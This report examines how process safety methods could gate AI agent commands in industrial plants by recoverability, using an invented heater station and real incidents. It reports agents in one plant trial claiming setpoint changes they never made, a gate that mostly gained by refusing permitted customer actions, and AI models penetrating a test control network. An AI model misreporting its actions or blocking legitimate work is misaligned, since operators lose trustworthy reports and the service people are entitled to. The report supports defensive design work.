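# Gating autonomous agent actions by recoverability using process safety methods

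## AI agents in industrial plants and how those plants are protected

Process safety is the branch of engineering that aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases in chemical and energy plants. Over several decades, its practitioners have worked out how to list the accidents a plant could have, place safeguards against each one, and judge whether those safeguards are reliable enough. AI agents, meaning AI systems that choose and issue commands themselves, have now begun to operate physical equipment in these plants. This creates a newer problem, because a command that takes about a second to send may take a technician, a vehicle and a day to undo.

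One response is to place a gate outside the agent, between it and the equipment, to allow, hold or refuse each command. An obvious way for the gate to distinguish commands is by recoverability, meaning whether people can undo an action's effects, who can do so, at what cost and how quickly. Process safety has many methods for classifying hazards and deciding how much protection each one needs. Few published works apply these methods directly to AI agents, so it is still unclear how well they transfer.

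### The levels of a plant

Industrial companies separate the computers that run machinery, which they call operational technology, from the ones that handle email and invoices. The Purdue model is the usual way to map these systems, in numbered levels from the physical process upwards. A thermometer on a pipe sits at level 0. A local controller at level 1 continually reads the thermometer and adjusts a valve automatically. Operators monitor and control one unit from screens at level 2, level 3 covers the whole site, and business networks make up levels 4 and 5. A command from an office computer to a valve normally has to pass through several of these systems, and the company can block it at each one.

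In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, used this map to sort the uses of AI in plants. The table below condenses the one in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
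| 0, field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data to train models and to spot deviations |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or help hold a known safe state |
| 2, local supervisory | Operator screens, supervisory control systems | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
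| 3, site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, databases of past readings | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office and enterprise IT | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant and office data together |

The agencies placed predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data that has already left the plant network. They were describing typical use, not setting a strict limit, although in the same document they ask operators to keep oversight and failsafe mechanisms around any AI they connect. Within a year, researchers had language models writing to a plant's controller.

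### What agents do in plants

Announcements often use "autonomous" for very different arrangements, which can be distinguished by who makes the final decision. With advice, software recommends a change and a person makes it. Under supervised control, software makes the change while an operator watches and can take over. Under unsupervised control, commands reach the equipment without anyone approving or watching each one.

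Advice is the least risky of these. Evonik described in November 2026 how its Oxeno business uses AI models at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers there simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models on the results. The models suggest efficient operating points on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to use them. The company says the first applications have cut steam use by around six percent. A bad recommendation can still do damage if a tired operator follows it, but the operator has a chance to reject it.

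Yokogawa (2025) installed several coordinated agents for the oil company Aramco at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a solvent called amine. They are reinforcement-learning controllers, which learn by trial and error to run one process well, and they are much narrower than an agent built on a large language model. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator before bringing them into service in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. The company's early figures show 10% to 15% less amine and steam use and a large drop in manual intervention by operators, but a detailed evaluation is still under way. The drop implies that operators still step in sometimes, so this looks like supervised control.

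Honeywell's Experion Cognition platform is harder to classify because Honeywell (2026) does not specify which decisions go through without an operator's approval, the detail that matters most to anyone designing a gate. The platform makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and handles abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. Honeywell demonstrated it live at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. In multiple pilots, its predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents.

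Agents built on language models are at an earlier stage. According to the short survey in *From Detection to Action* (2026), researchers are increasingly trying them as a supervisory layer above conventional automation. Some have also used them for lower-level control. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a language model in the cloud set the power of two heaters on a small laboratory rig, while a second agent checked whether each proposal would bring the average temperature closer to the target. After a fixed number of attempts, the system applied the best action available. This rule is sensible for a bench-top heater, where a poor command presumably puts the temperature off by a few degrees.

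The most informative trial so far took place on a real air-handling plant in South Korea, of the kind that dries air for industrial dry rooms. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints, the target values that a controller tries to hold. Every command had to pass through code that the agent could not alter. The code checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in the permitted range, and whether a person had recently written to the plant. It then applied limits on the size of each step, the total change and the waiting time between changes. If the command passed, the code wrote the value, read it back and logged it. No person approved individual commands, so this comes close to unsupervised control within tight limits.

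The agents brought the temperature or humidity into the target band in 12 of 14 runs. The code refused 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint that the run did not allow. In 11 of those cases it was the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint. Most of the other refused commands broke the limit on total change. Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but left them to discover the limits through refusals, so the refusal rate is not a measure of recklessness. The refusals do show that an agent with good knowledge of a plant will try to adjust whatever that knowledge connects to its goal.

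More worryingly, agents in at least four of the 14 runs reported setpoint changes that they had never made. In one run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with read-back values. When it noticed that the setpoint hadn't moved, it blamed the plant. A gate must therefore take the state of the equipment from instruments and logs, never from the agent's account of its actions. Recovery was easy in this trial. After every run, the test program restored the original setpoint from a computer and read it back to confirm it. Nothing the agents were allowed to do required a person to go and repair the equipment.

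The best candidate for unsupervised control in a stricter sense is an agent that decides by itself whether to reboot a live process. Le and Stadler (2026) describe it in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, and Pogorelec (2026) reported on it in September in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*. Le and Stadler built a replica of an industrial network with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. An intruder tries to tamper with the tanks. The defending agent, also trained by reinforcement learning, receives only six counts of network packets in each time step and estimates from them how far the intruder has got. It can then wait, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything in the supervisory and control networks. A reset reboots the machine and renews its credentials, and it can temporarily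 interrupt operations.

On the replica, the best version of the agent did nearly as well as a strategy with a full view of the intruder's moves. Pogorelec notes that the agent's estimates rely on a model of how this particular intruder behaves. A bigger limitation for recoverability is that, in Le and Stadler's mathematics, resetting a tank process always returns it to normal operation at the next time step. They list the assumption of immediate effects among their limitations and leave operational safety to future work. The agent has therefore learned when to restart equipment in a model where restarting always works, which isn't true of plenty of real equipment.

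*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective across eight scenarios in a test at an isolated laboratory of the consultancy Booz Allen. The models went from a breached perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

Remote sites may be among the next places to use agents. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (Lee, 2026) mentions companies exploring agents for battery farms, solar farms, wind farms and mines. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, and has an interest in making the subject sound urgent. But the list is plausible, and many such sites have few or no staff.

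### How a plant protects itself

Industrial plants normally use several protections in sequence to prevent an accident, so that each can act if the earlier ones fail. A vessel heated by a gas burner is one example.

The basic process control system comes first. It runs continuously to keep the plant within its normal range, for example by comparing the temperature with the setpoint and making small adjustments to the fuel valve. It follows whatever setpoint it is given, so if an agent sets the temperature too high, the system will heat the process to that temperature unless someone has built in a limit.

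If the temperature drifts out of range anyway, an alarm alerts an operator, who has to notice it, work out the cause and respond in time. Platforms like Honeywell's do part of this work, which affects how well the alarm works as a check on the AI.

The next protection is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches, separate from the control system. It brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. Each task it performs, such as cutting off the fuel at high temperature, is called a safety function. Because the system usually does nothing visible, faults in it are hard to notice, so plants test it on a schedule.

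Relief devices work by physical force. A relief valve opens when pressure overcomes a spring, and it needs no software or electricity. Emergency response comes last and includes firefighting, evacuation and walls that contain spills. By then the accident has started, and the aim is to keep it small.

Engineers call a safeguard a protection layer when it can stop a given accident sequence by itself. They use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to roughly estimate how often an accident would get past all the layers, counting only those that are independent of what started the sequence and of each other.

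The safe state is the condition in which a particular hazard can no longer lead to harm. For an overheating vessel, this usually means that the fuel is off and the burner is out. A trip is a shutdown to that state, either automatic or on command. A demand is any event that requires a protection layer to act, such as the temperature crossing its limit. The process safety time is the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and the harm, if nothing intervenes. If a fuel valve sticks open and the vessel would rupture 20 minutes later, the process safety time is 20 minutes. The sensor, the logic and the shut-off valve must all finish their work well within that time, and so must an operator if the protection depends on one. A bad command from an agent can also start a dangerous deviation.

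IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts in any industry. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. It covers a safety instrumented system from the first hazard study to its removal from service, and uses safety integrity levels to grade how reliable each safety function must be.

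### The heater station

The worked examples use a single invented site, the heater station, because real plants are too complicated to serve as a running example across the methods. All its numbers are illustrative.

The unstaffed station stands alone, 90 minutes by road from the control room. Fire crews would have to use the same road. A gas-fired heater keeps a tank of viscous product warm enough to pump. If the burner stays off for about 12 hours, the product solidifies. A remote controller on the site, at Purdue level 1, holds the temperature by adjusting the gas. Its readings appear on the operators' screens in the control room, where a high-temperature alarm also sounds. A separate safety instrumented system at the station cuts the gas if the temperature keeps rising, and the tank has a relief vent.

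An agent built on a large language model looks after the station from the control room. It can do six things:

- read the trends of temperature, level and gas flow;
- move the temperature setpoint;
- transfer product to a second tank;
- trip the burner;
- load a new configuration, meaning new settings and control logic, into the remote controller;
- open a drain that empties product onto the ground.

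These look much alike to the agent because each is a short message over the same connection, and the controller acknowledges each in about the same way.

Process safety would normally treat the trip as the cautious command. Once the burner has tripped, someone at the station has to reset it by hand. Real burner systems often require this because unburned gas may have collected in the heater, and a person should check before relighting it. Having the burner out is the safe state against overheating, but it does not protect against cooling. The product has about 12 hours after the trip. The drive to the station takes an hour and a half of that, and it can start only once someone has noticed the burner is out and a technician is free to go.

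## Classifying actions by what it takes to undo them

The burner trip shows why a gate cannot simply divide commands into reversible and irreversible ones. The agent cannot undo a trip, but a technician can with a simple reset until the product solidifies. A useful definition of reversibility has to account for who is undoing the action and when.

### A definition of recoverability

Suppose an action takes the plant from state *s* to state *s′*. The action is recoverable for a given actor if that actor can take further actions that bring the plant from *s′* back to an accepted set of states *G*, within a time *T* and a cost *C*. *T* is measured from when the action takes effect, so it has to cover noticing the problem and travelling as well as the repair.

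Changing the actor, *G*, *T* or *C* can change whether an action is recoverable. For the agent, the trip is unrecoverable at any *T*. Assuming for illustration that the reset takes ten minutes at the burner, the trip is recoverable for a technician who leaves at once on the 90-minute drive if *T* is two hours, but not if *T* is one hour. Even with a two-hour *T*, it is unrecoverable if *C* is two hours of the technician's time, because the company also pays for the drive back, and driving both ways takes three hours.

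*G* is the easiest term to get wrong. It could include any state in which the burner is lit and the product is warm enough to pump. A stricter *G* might also require the tank to be at its setpoint, which would take longer to reach because the product has cooled. Nobody can reach a *G* that contains only the exact original state, because the heater has burned gas and time has passed.

*G* should describe the product and the equipment rather than the controller's settings, because restoring the settings may not restore the physical state. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose grip slips on the cap of a vial. The cap may move and its threads may partly disengage, and returning the arm to its earlier pose does not put the cap back. At the heater station, the agent can restore an old setpoint in about a second, but the tank may need hours to return to its old temperature.

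*T* is also different from the recovery window. The operating company chooses *T* based on how long it can do without the heater, while the recovery window depends on the physics. The product solidifies about 12 hours after the trip, so the technician has to set off within 10 hours and 20 minutes. If the technician leaves later than that, resetting the burner no longer works and recovery takes much longer.

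This definition is not established plant practice. The closest published match is in automated planning research. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives each recovery step a cost and checks whether an agent can return to its earlier state within a budget. It distinguishes a weak budget, which covers the lowest-cost route back that could work, from a strong budget, which covers recovery even in the worst case.

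Canonaco and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that places an order and then has to get the item back into the cart. If the order has shipped, the lowest-cost way back takes 12 units, 10 of them for the return. But the item may become unavailable before the agent can add it again, and the agent would then have to go back to searching, possibly many times. Recovery would eventually succeed, but its cost has no upper limit. Among 1,871 actions from standard planning problems, they could certify a possible way back for 900 and a finite worst-case cost for only 383. They suggest that an agent should ask a human before taking an action with no acceptable worst-case bound.

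That advice suits plants well. A technician may need several attempts to relight a burner, so a recovery time measured when everything goes well is only a weak budget, and a gate should use the strong one. The model would need changes, though, because it has a single actor, doesn't represent time, and assumes that states change only when the agent acts, whereas a tank cools by itself.

### Where the idea comes from

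The idea predates agents built on language models. In planning research, an action is reversible if other actions can return the world to its original state. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, credit earlier versions from 2008 and 2016. They define reversibility relative to a set of starting states, because an action may be reversible from some states but not others.

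*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) built something close to a gate. It trained simulated robots to do a task and, at the same time, to return to the starting position. Before each action, the system estimated how likely the return was to succeed. If the estimate was too low, it blocked the action and began the return. A human "hard reset" remained the fallback, much like a visit to the heater station. In a small grid world, a stricter threshold cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening the training. The robots still learned partly by getting stuck, which is much less acceptable with a tank of hot product than in a simulator.

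Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found two problems with penalising an agent whenever it can't return to its starting state. The penalty is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. It also gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In their example, an agent takes a dish off a sushi conveyor so that a customer can't eat it. Their alternative, relative reachability, compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state. A plant changes constantly as people use it, so *G* also has to allow for changes that would have happened anyway.

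### Reversibility Classes

In November, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposed Reversibility Classes, a set of five labels for software tools. This is the most directly usable scheme for today's agents. The table summarizes the five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
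| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent, at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort; also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate the effect, as with disclosed information | Never act without explicit authorisation |

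An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- the system has a full record of the earlier state;
- the agent already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help;
- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet the condition about records but fail the other two. In a plant, the outside party could be a downstream unit that has already used the overheated product.

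In the definition's terms, the agent is the actor for R1, and *G* contains only the original state. R2 allows a wider *G* and limits *C*. *T* appears only as an optional "undo window" field. When an action has several effects, the hardest one to undo determines its class, and any call the software does not recognise counts as R4. A company can lower some actions to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but if the save fails, the action returns to its original class.

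Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to tools. They compared their labels with the hints that tool developers supply, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The labels and hints differed for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. In 20 cases, a gate that relied on the hints would have allowed a call without approval where the researchers' label required it, which is a reason not to build a gate on the hints alone. But the researchers' labels are drafts written with AI assistance, so a mismatch does not show whether the label or the hint is right.

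A human review gives more reason for caution. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the existing label, and 67 of the others were stricter. The disagreement was worst for R1 (restorable), where the reviewer agreed with the registry on only one of 31 tools. Mistakes in R1 matter most because that class lets an agent change things without asking.

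The tests of undo procedures are the most useful part for anyone running a plant. The agent made a change, a second change represented a colleague's later work, and the researchers then ran the undo. Restoring a saved copy of a file erased the colleague's edit in all eight trials. A merging procedure kept the edit if it was in a separate paragraph and stopped for a decision if the two changes overlapped. In Git, which tracks versions of files, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's commit in place.

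The database test is the most worrying. The agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table destroyed that row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that only compared the states before and after would have reported a perfect recovery.

The same thing could easily happen with a setpoint. If the agent raises it, an operator lowers it to deal with a problem, and the gate then undoes the agent's change by restoring the original value, the gate erases the operator's correction. Joo and Kim's code in the South Korean trial checked for recent human changes before each command, and an automatic undo needs the same check.

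Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge several limits to their work. They chose the tests by hand to examine particular claims, and they did not test changes that happen at the same moment as an undo. Their only reviewer was also an author. They tested the gate by replaying recorded agent runs through it rather than in live use. They do not claim that the labels are accurate throughout the registry, or that using the scheme reduces harm.

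### Other ways to judge an action

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (April 2026) examine what happens when a user changes the instructions while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes: idempotent (by which they mean that the action changes nothing outside the agent), reversible, compensable and irreversible. Under their cost principle, when actions conflict with the new instructions, idempotent ones need no correction and reversible ones need only the inverse step. Correcting compensable actions carries overhead that no planning can avoid, and after an irreversible action the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions.

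This follows almost immediately from the definitions, but Zhai and colleagues conclude from it that reducing the work needed to undo an action takes different tools, not a smarter agent. In their simulated office and travel tasks, undoing work only as far back as the earliest conflict gave results about as good as starting over, and wasted 0.78 steps per run instead of 11.41.

Changing the tools is harder in a plant. A remote reset on the heater station would let the agent undo a trip in seconds, but it would also remove the on-site check for unburned gas.

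Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate in October that searches for a way back before letting a call through. A person first writes down what can undo each tool's effects, using five tiers:

- an exact inverse;
- an inverse that works only while some condition holds;
- a compensation with some loss;
- an irreversible use of something;
- an effect outside the system.

The gate assembles a candidate recovery sequence, scores each step from 0 to 1, and gives the whole sequence the lowest of those scores. It refuses any action whose sequence scores below 0.80. Among these schemes, the conditional tier comes closest to making the recovery window part of the decision.

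Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service domain. In one airline test, the full gate raised the reward by 0.080, while a reduced version that could not find a way to undo any change, and so refused nearly everything, raised it by 0.087. The benefit may therefore come from blocking more actions. In retail, the gate often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted. The researchers also note that finding a candidate recovery sequence does not prove that recovery will work, and that nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

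If this kind of gate listed only the agent's own commands, its search would find no way to relight the burner, so it would block the burner trip even while the tank was overheating.

### How often agents do irreversible things

Counting an agent's tools shows little about how it uses them, since it may read temperatures thousands of times and never open the drain. The best measurement of actual use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

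That is a small share, but at that rate an agent making 1,000 calls a day would take eight irreversible actions daily. The figure is also very weak evidence about plants. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and this kind of sample gives more weight to jobs with many small steps, like repeated file edits. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls and could not tell real actions from tests. One group of calls involved moving containers of metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories, so a few agents may already be handling dangerous materials. A gate designer would need the same measurement for commands to plant equipment, broken down by who could undo them.

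### Why severity is a separate question

Recoverability describes how hard an action is to undo, and severity describes how much harm it could do, including before it is undone. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats these as separate factors in deciding how closely to monitor an agent. It calls severity "stakes", and its high-stakes examples include tasks that affect someone's health or safety. Its examples of irreversible actions include financial transactions and deleting data. The third factor is affordances, or what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing and combining tools freely or keeping a memory between sessions.

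At the heater station, how hard an action is to undo doesn't determine how much harm it does. The agent can reverse a dangerous setpoint increase in a second, but the hot product could injure someone before anyone notices the change. Opening the drain for a moment spills a little product that nobody will put back, but does little harm. Emptying the whole tank through the same drain is also irreversible and does far more harm. The trip is hard to undo, but it is the right command in an emergency.

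Waghmare and Sufi accept this point and do not offer their classes as a substitute for judging severity. A gate that considers only recoverability would restrict the trip more tightly than the setpoint, even though the setpoint could have the more severe consequences.

### The six commands at the heater station

The table applies Reversibility Classes to the agent's six commands. The labels and recovery routes are illustrative and assume a control-room operator can pump product back from the second tank.

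| Command | Class | How to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Read trends | R0 | Nothing to undo |
| Move the setpoint | R1 if only the number counts; R3 as a change of physical state | The agent restores the number in a second, and the temperature follows over hours |
| Transfer product | R3 | An operator pumps it back from the control room |
| Trip the burner | R3 | A technician drives out and resets it |
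| Load a configuration | R1 with a saved copy, if the controller still responds; otherwise R3 | The agent reloads the old copy, or a technician does it on site |
| Open the drain | R4 | A crew can clean the ground, but the product is lost |

R0 and R4 work reasonably well here, but the classes between them are harder to apply. R3 includes changes of physical state, which most plant commands are meant to make. Read literally, R3 covers moving the setpoint by half a degree, so the agent would have to ask every time. An engineer could be more lenient and call the half-degree change R1, but then a 40-degree change would get the same label unless someone wrote a rule about the size of the change. The scheme allows such rules, but someone who knows the heater has to write them.

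R3 also doesn't distinguish between the people needed to undo an action. The transfer and the trip are both R3 because both require a human, but the transfer needs an operator who is already at a desk and could start pumping within minutes, while the trip needs someone with a vehicle and three free hours.

The biggest gap is in time and effort. Suppose that clearing solidified product from the tank and pipes takes a month. If a technician reaches the burner two hours after a trip, recovery takes ten minutes of work there, but if nobody reaches it for 13 hours, recovery takes the full month. Both trips are R3, and the agent sent the same command in each case. Waghmare and Sufi note that R3 combines different kinds of difficulty and that actions with the same label can have very different recovery routes.

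A gate for this station would work better if it stored the terms of the definition alongside the label. For the trip, the actor is a technician on site, and the accepted states are those with the burner lit and the product warm enough to pump. Recovery takes 100 minutes from departure and a little over three hours of the technician's time, and the window closes after 12 hours. On a weekday morning with a technician free, there is a comfortable margin. The label is still R3 if snow has closed the road, even though the margin may be gone before anyone sends the command.

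## Actions that can be undone only on site

The burner at the heater station can be reset only in person, so the state of the road matters. Plants need people on site for several unrelated reasons, and the reason largely determines how long recovery takes. An engineer may have deliberately required the visit, the connection may have failed, the equipment may have broken, or the material inside it may have changed. Sometimes most of the equipment still works, but someone has to check thousands of places before a restart.

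### Trips that wait for a person

A safety system that responded only to the current sensor reading could be dangerous. Suppose the temperature at the heater station passes its limit and the system shuts the gas valve. The burner goes out and the tank cools. Once the reading fell below the limit, the valve would reopen and let gas into a hot heater with no flame. Engineers prevent this with a latch, a circuit or piece of logic that holds the valve shut until someone resets the latch, whatever the sensor reads.

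Latching is established plant practice. IEC 61511 requires a safety instrumented system to hold the safe state until it is reset, unless the system's written specification makes an exception. The specification must also describe how the reset works. The standard doesn't require the person resetting the system to stand next to the equipment, so designers decide whether to require this, subject to any stricter code that applies.

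NFPA 86, the US standard for industrial ovens and furnaces, requires an operator to intervene manually before a heating system returns to normal operation after a safety shutdown. The operator can check for unburned gas and find out why the burner went out. If the system kept trying to relight itself, nobody would diagnose the fault, and each failed attempt could add more gas.

Power companies use lockout relays for similar reasons. When protective equipment detects a fault inside a transformer, the relay opens the breakers that feed the transformer and blocks commands to close them again. Many of these relays have a handle that someone must turn by hand to reset them. Putting power back into a damaged transformer can set it on fire, and an operator in a distant control room may be unable to see the damage.

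A latch is a design choice, so a company can adjust it. For example, it could allow a remote reset after a trip caused by a brief power cut but require a visit after the flame fails unexpectedly. How recoverable a trip is would then depend on its cause. Recoverability also depends on which command puts the flame out. Many burners have an ordinary stop, after which the control system can restart them, and a trip through the safety system, which latches and requires someone to drive to the site. The heater station's agent can only trip the burner.

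### When commands no longer get through

Loading a configuration can accidentally cut off remote access to the heater station. Suppose the new configuration contains a wrong network address. The remote controller accepts it, restarts and drops off the network. The agent still has a copy of the old configuration but no way to deliver it. The agent can also lose access if the load stops halfway. Reversibility Classes do not cover that second case, because Waghmare and Sufi assume each call succeeds as requested when they classify it, and leave malfunctions out of their model. A gate for a plant would have to account for malfunctions.

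Some routers can recover from a wrong network address by loading a new configuration on trial and automatically restoring the old one unless an engineer confirms within a few minutes that the connection still works. The same feature in a remote controller would replace some site visits with a short wait, but changing the control logic and then changing it back while a burner is lit has its own risks.

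The best-known case of a fix that could not reach the broken machines is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on other companies' Windows computers. According to its *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), the faulty file was timestamped 04:09 UTC and the good version 05:27, so the company took about 78 minutes to replace the faulty file. But some computers kept crashing and could not stay online long enough to receive the good version. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* offered a workaround for them.

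The outage took down 8.5 million devices. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta Air Lines staff had to repair and reboot each affected system manually and then synchronize the applications. Delta's chief executive said that the airline had reset 40,000 servers and that the disruption had cost it $500 million in five days, according to CIO Dive. Manual repair doesn't always require someone on site, because administrators can reach some servers through a separate management connection. An unstaffed site could also use such a connection, as long as the connection doesn't depend on the failed controller.

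In December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies, striking all three within 30 minutes. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which relies on interviews with company staff, reports that they also left communication devices at substations inoperable. With the remote controls out, crews went to the substations and closed breakers by hand. The outage lasted up to six hours in some areas, according to CFR's *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine*.

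All three companies had restored power but were still operating under constraints when CISA published its account about two months later. Recovery took hours if *G*, the set of accepted states, includes any state in which customers have power, but months if *G* also requires normal operation from the control room. A company that records only the shorter time will underestimate how long it needs crews near its substations.

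A working connection is also of little use if no remote worker is free to respond. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis met dark traffic lights across the area. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer, much like a latch with a remote reset. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a surge of these requests created a backlog.

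Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that response times began to worsen at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles operated in the blacked-out area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them for ordinary traffic reasons. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

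The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars. Waymo declined to tell city officials how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, so the recovery time for each car is unknown. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

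A company with many unstaffed sites could have the same kind of queue. For example, 20 copies of the heater station might all be 90 minutes from one depot with two technicians when a dip in gas pressure trips every burner at once. Each visit takes three hours and ten minutes, including the drive back, so each technician can reset four burners before the 12 hours are up. The product solidifies at the other 12 stations, even though each needed only ten minutes of work.

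### Changed material and damaged equipment

A reset cannot restore material that has already changed. If the agent transfers product into a tank holding a different grade, an operator can pump the same volume back, but it will be a blend. The level and temperature in the first tank could both return to their old values, so instruments may miss the change and only a sample would reveal it. Similarly, the database in Waghmare and Sufi's test matched its original state after the undo had destroyed someone's row.

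Equipment damage is easier to recognise, but repairing it may be only part of the work. In September 2018, a gas accident in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts damaged customers' equipment, and restarting service required a visit to every building. A crew working for Columbia Gas had shut off an old cast-iron main, but the regulators that controlled pressure in the local network still took their readings from it. When pressure in the main fell, the regulators opened wider and let high-pressure gas into pipes built for low pressure. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) puts the sudden rise in pressure at 3:57 p.m., within minutes of the crew's work. The fires and explosions killed one person and damaged 131 buildings.

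The company's monitoring centre in Ohio received the alarms but could not control the network remotely. Technicians had to go to the regulator stations to close the valves, and they did not finish until 7:24 p.m., almost three and a half hours after the pressure rose. A remote shut-off could have saved much of that time, which is an argument for giving a control room, and perhaps an agent, more power to shut things down.

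A remote shut-off would still have required house visits, because cutting off gas puts out the flames in every appliance on the network, and gas that returns to an unlit appliance can escape into the building. From about midnight, crews of two technicians and two emergency workers went to each house to shut off the meter, according to the NTSB. The shutdown affected 10,894 customers, and 586 technicians and 57 supervisors from 27 gas companies came to help.

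Most customers had to wait three months to get their gas back. *Independent Assessment of Columbia Gas of Massachusetts’ Merrimack Valley Restoration Program* (Herdes and Campbell, 2020) reports that the company brought in about 5,000 people, with nearly 1,200 in the field on a typical day, and replaced much of the old network with a higher-pressure one. Gas was ready at the meters by October 29, but the work inside homes, where the pressure had ruined furnaces and other appliances, was not substantially complete until December 12. Because the three months included repairing damage and laying new pipes as well as visiting homes, relighting the same homes after a clean shutdown would presumably have been much quicker.

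Working so quickly caused problems later. In 2019, Columbia Gas checked 717 service lines connected to old mains with new pipe inside them, and 337 needed further work, although some of the faults were older than the accident. That September, nine months after the official restoration ended, a contractor for the city turned an old valve that the company should have put out of use, and the valve cut through a live gas pipe. More than 100 people had to leave their homes.

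### Four kinds of on-site recovery

The R3 label covers almost all of these cases, from a ten-minute reset to months of construction. They could be divided further by what people have to do on site. The division below is illustrative and does not come from any standard, and the crews and times for the heater station are invented.

| Kind of recovery | Heater station example | Who goes | Time from departure | Parts | What must stay safe meanwhile |
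|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local reset | Burner tripped, product still warm | One burner technician | 1 hour 40 minutes | None | Gas stays off; product stays warm enough to pump |
| Local repair, parts in stock | Controller dead after a failed load | One control technician | 2 hours 30 minutes | Spare controller from the company's store | Safety system works without the controller; product stays warm enough to pump |
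| Rebuild or replacement | Product solid in the tank and pipes | Pipe crew and heating specialists | About a month | New pipe, temporary heaters | Nobody relights the burner under solid product |
| No recovery | Tank drained onto the ground | Clean-up crew | Never, for the lost product | None would help | No flames near the spill; product stays out of streams |

Whether an action leads to a repair or a replacement may depend on which spare parts the company keeps in stock. Suppose the heater's gas valve closes when the controller fails, as it is often designed to. The burner goes out and the tank starts to cool. With a spare controller in stock, a technician can have the station running the same day. If the part takes three weeks to arrive, the product will solidify long before then, and the company will need a month of pipe work as well as a new controller. Buying one spare could move this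 action up a row in the table, from a month of work to a day.

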